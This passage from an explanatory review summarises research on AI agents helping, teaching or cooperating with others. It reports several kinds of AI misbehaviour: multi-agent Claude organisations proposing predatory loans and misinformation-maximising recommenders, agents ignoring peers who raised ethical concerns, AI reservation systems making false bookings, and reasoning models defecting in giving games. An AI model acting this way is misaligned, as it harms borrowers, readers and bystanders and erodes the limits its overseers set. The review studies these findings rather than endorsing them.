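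In simulations where another language model played the programmer, this training raised the success rate on difficult coding problems by an average of 192 percent compared with more ordinary training. Ellis and colleagues also had 18 people each try the new assistant and an untrained one limited to short suggestions, and 78 percent said they would enjoy using the new one more. The new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained one, and people accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent.

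The results show that designers can train a language model to leave important decisions to someone else, but not that a capable agent would choose to do so, because Ellis and colleagues gave the assistant that aim. They also don't show enhancement, because the assistant saved people some typing but nobody tested whether they programmed better afterwards without it. An agent that set out to maximise someone's empowerment might teach them, but it might find it easier to keep doing the routine work for them.

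### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that gives one person more influence can leave someone else with less, for example by pushing a box out of its user's way and into a corridor that another person needs. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how often this happens in simulated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. The user and the bystander each receive a reward for reaching a goal, which then moves to another cell.

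The assistant learns to help the user, and its objective does not include the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues say that the assistant has disempowered the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment is lower with this assistant than with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

They prove that this must happen under a certain condition. Suppose the trained assistant makes 10 more moves than the reference assistant that help the user and harm the bystander, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.3 units. If everything else the assistant does benefits the bystander by at most 2 units, the bystander loses at least 1 unit overall. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, so we can't use it to estimate how common such losses are.

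In the simulations, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 percent of the randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions. The proportion changed greatly when Yang and colleagues gave the assistant a different objective on the same grids. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, which suggests that a capable assistant with a suitable objective could help the user without harming the bystander.

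The users and bystanders in these grids follow fixed routines. Real bystanders might find a way around the obstacle, complain or fight back. An enhancer that made one recipient more capable could face resistance from people who were worse off as a result, even if the recipient was grateful. The simple account of the incentive counts only what the enhancer and the recipient produce together, but an enhancer would also have to consider the expected damage from that resistance.

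### Learning to teach

Some artificial agents learn to improve their teammates' behaviour. In *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Omidshafiei and colleagues trained agents to decide when to ask a teammate for advice and what advice to give when asked. These agents learned their tasks significantly faster than agents using earlier teaching methods, and coordinated on tasks where those methods failed.

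This is closer to enhancement, because the pupil can keep what it has learned. But all the agents on a team received the same reward for the task, and the training also rewarded teachers for their pupils' progress. Suppose a lesson lowers the teacher's own reward by 4 points and raises the pupil's by 10. If both agents receive the team's total, the teacher gains 6 points and training will reinforce teaching. If each agent receives only its own reward, the teacher loses 4, and training will discourage teaching unless the improved pupil later does something useful for the teacher.

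Between these cases, a teacher would benefit from the lesson if it received more than 0.4 of the pupil's gain. Experiments with shared rewards show that artificial agents can learn how to teach, but sharing the reward removes the main reason an agent might refuse.

### Language models in games of giving and keeping

Economists study how people behave when rewards aren't shared by having them play games in which they can pay to benefit someone else. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested eight language models on six such games. It compared four ordinary models with four reasoning models, which are counterparts that work through a problem at length before answering.

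Three of the games measure giving. In the dictator game, the model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model and its partner each have 100 points, and each can keep them or give them to the other, who receives double. In the public goods game, four players each keep 100 points or put them into a common fund, which doubles them and divides the total equally among all four.

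The table shows the average share the model gave away in the dictator game and the percentage of 100 trials in which it cooperated in the other two games. In each cell, the first figure is for the ordinary model and the second is for its reasoning counterpart.

| Models | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
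| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

Different models may differ in more than reasoning, so to test whether reasoning itself caused the drop, Li and Shirado also varied how much a single model reasoned. GPT-4o cooperated in 96 percent of public goods games when it answered directly, but in only 33 percent when it first wrote out 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by 58 percent.

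The other three games measure how readily a model gives up points to punish selfish players. In one, the model could give up 6 points to take 30 from a player who had taken points from someone else. GPT-4o did so in 98 percent of trials and o1, a reasoning model, in 59 percent. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning model, but the results for DeepSeek and Claude varied from game to game.

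Finally, Li and Shirado had groups of four agents play the public goods game for ten rounds, without telling them how many rounds there would be. Groups of only GPT-4o cooperated almost all the time and earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of only o1. (These figures seem to count only what a group gained by contributing, since a group that cooperated fully would end up with 4,000 points more than one that kept everything.) In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. GPT-4o then became less cooperative, and o1 became somewhat more cooperative. Groups with two of each cooperated 57.5 percent of the time at the start and less than 50 percent by the end.

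A player who puts 100 points into the common fund raises the group's total return by 200 but gets back only 50. In the account of the incentive, c is 100, D is 200 and s is 0.25, so contributing brings a net loss of 50 in a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, the giver gets nothing back. A model that refuses to give in these games is responding to the incentive, and the same reasoning could lead it to invest in a recipient when it would gain from doing so. Its refusal therefore doesn't show that agents that reason well won't enhance other minds.

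The results suggest that generosity alone may be an unreliable reason to expect help from a more capable agent. The repeated game is more worrying than the single rounds, because the o1 groups missed a gain that would have benefited all of them. Full cooperation would have given each member 200 points a round instead of 100. Enhancement is often similar, because the enhancer gives something up first and depends on what others do later.

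The effect of reasoning varied widely between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated almost as often with extended thinking as without it, and DeepSeek-V3 usually kept its points even without explicit reasoning. Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning techniques first developed for games such as poker may have made models competitive, but they don't test this, and it wouldn't explain why Claude changed so little. How a company trains its models seems to matter at least as much as whether they reason. All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for later ones.

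### Groups that drop a shared constraint

Agents that work towards a common goal can create a different problem. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single AI agents with "AI organisations", groups of agents that have different roles, communicate, and pursue one goal. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the main experiments used its Claude Opus 4.1 model for every agent.

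Each of the 12 tasks involved a conflict between a business goal and an ethical one. In ten, the agents acted as consultants in situations based on US federal agencies' actions against companies. In the other two, they wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis at limited cost. For the consulting tasks, the ethics score measured how well a proposal followed the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. For the software, it depended on how much misinformation the program recommended or how many cases of sepsis it missed.

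On average, organisations scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics. One task asked for ways to make a bank's consumer lending more profitable. A single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending, and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances instead. An organisation proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that would refinance automatically. The single agent scored 0.1 out of 1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics, according to Shen and colleagues' summary for Anthropic's blog.

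Single agents refused tasks more often, but this explains only about 22 percent of the difference in ethics scores on the consulting tasks. Human judges who didn't know where the proposals came from also found the organisations' proposals less ethical.

Shen and colleagues found two likely causes in the agents' messages. Managers divided the work into narrow jobs, and an agent asked only to project revenue or search the web usually ignored the ethics of the whole plan. When building the news program, single agents often added fixed rules to filter out suspicious articles, while organisations mostly did not. Agents also failed to correct one another. In the consulting tasks, other agents ignored emails from those that raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, even though it had written a more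 balanced program itself.

Every member of the group was the same model, so the study's results apply to copies of an agent as well as to other minds. In this study, a limit that the model respected on its own could disappear when each copy saw only part of the job, even though no copy's goals had changed. An agent that runs many copies of itself therefore can't be sure that the group will respect the limits it respects alone. An enhancer that cares how its partners get results would have to count this as a drawback of working in a group, whether it enhances the other members or copies itself.

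The results also complicate the claim that organisations are more effective. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the organisations' disadvantage on ethics in the consulting tasks fell from 0.48 to about 0.05, and their advantage on business fell from 0.55 to 0.06. Much of that advantage may therefore have come from being willing to propose things that a single agent would not, rather than from having better ideas. A wider search could still explain some of it, since organisations with the older model tried a greater variety of methods in the sepsis task than single agents did.

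With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost vanished in the sepsis task but stayed the same size in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini, though GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. The effect depends on the model and the task, and a good result for a single agent doesn't guarantee a good result for a group.

### Learning in a world that adapts

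In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual way of training AI prepares it badly for cooperation. They call this training solipsistic because it treats the world as if it doesn't react to the AI. It assumes that the AI's behaviour doesn't affect the data it learns from, that the world will stay the same after training, and that other agents are just part of the environment for the AI to predict.

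Trivedi and colleagues imagine three AI reservation systems in San Francisco that learn to make false bookings so that their users will always have a table. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices because demand seems high. Although every system does what its designers asked, fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner. The researchers call this kind of optimisation self-undermining, because the harder an AI exploits a pattern in other agents' behaviour, the faster those agents change it.

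They define cooperation as the process by which many agents settle on one of several stable arrangements, preferably a good one. They argue that even an extremely capable AI could be poor at cooperating if it had learned only from tasks that never responded to it.

Trivedi and colleagues question whether even a very capable AI could predict how others will respond. They argue that nobody has data on a situation the AI will create, that people may change their behaviour because they expect the AI to predict it, and that the number of possible combinations of responses is enormous. They add that even accurate prediction wouldn't make a decision legitimate if the people it affected had no say in it.

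The first three points show that an agent can't predict others perfectly, but it rarely needs to in order to benefit from cooperating, just as a chess player can play well without foreseeing every reply. An AI that kept learning after its release could also discover how others respond, much as people do. The argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of training on fixed tasks than as a forecast about every superintelligence. Trivedi and colleagues also reject the idea that competition alone will produce cooperation. They say competition leads to cooperation only when partners deal with each other repeatedly and can recognise and punish one another, and that many interactions with AI don't meet these conditions.

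This argument matters for enhancement because the value of enhancing a mind depends on how that mind responds. The recipient may use a new skill to help the enhancer, but it may also leave or demand a larger share of what they produce together. An agent trained only on problems that stay the same would have little experience of such responses, so it could underestimate the contribution of a more capable partner or the risk.

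Trivedi and colleagues also describe how AI could unintentionally make people less capable. Junior radiologists who train with AI annotations may learn to see only what the AI sees, and senior ones may lose skills they no longer practise. Both would then catch fewer of the AI's errors. The combined accuracy of radiologists and AI could still remain high for years, because the AI would do most of the image analysis. An AI that valued an independent check would have a reason to keep radiologists in practice, but one that learned only from current combined accuracy might never discover that reason.

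### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments gave a highly capable agent resources and let it choose whether to use them to improve another mind. In the grid experiments, the agents could only move themselves or boxes. The assistants' objective was to help, and the models in the economic games could give away points but not skills.

Researchers could directly test whether a capable model chooses to improve a weaker one by giving it a budget of computing power and a long series of tasks. It could spend the budget on training the weaker model, running another copy of itself, or doing its own work. The weaker model would later do some tasks without help, to show whether the training had lasting effects. The weaker model would also need to be free to keep some of its earnings or work for someone else.

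A single decision to train the weaker model would be little evidence that an agent was following the incentive, because companies train language models to be helpful. The researchers would have to vary the terms and see whether the decision changed. In the first numerical example of the incentive, when the alternative use of the resources returned 15, enhancement became the better choice once the enhancer's share of the gain passed 0.35. An agent following the incentive should start training the weaker model at about that share, whereas one that trained it at every share, or at none, would be acting for some other reason.
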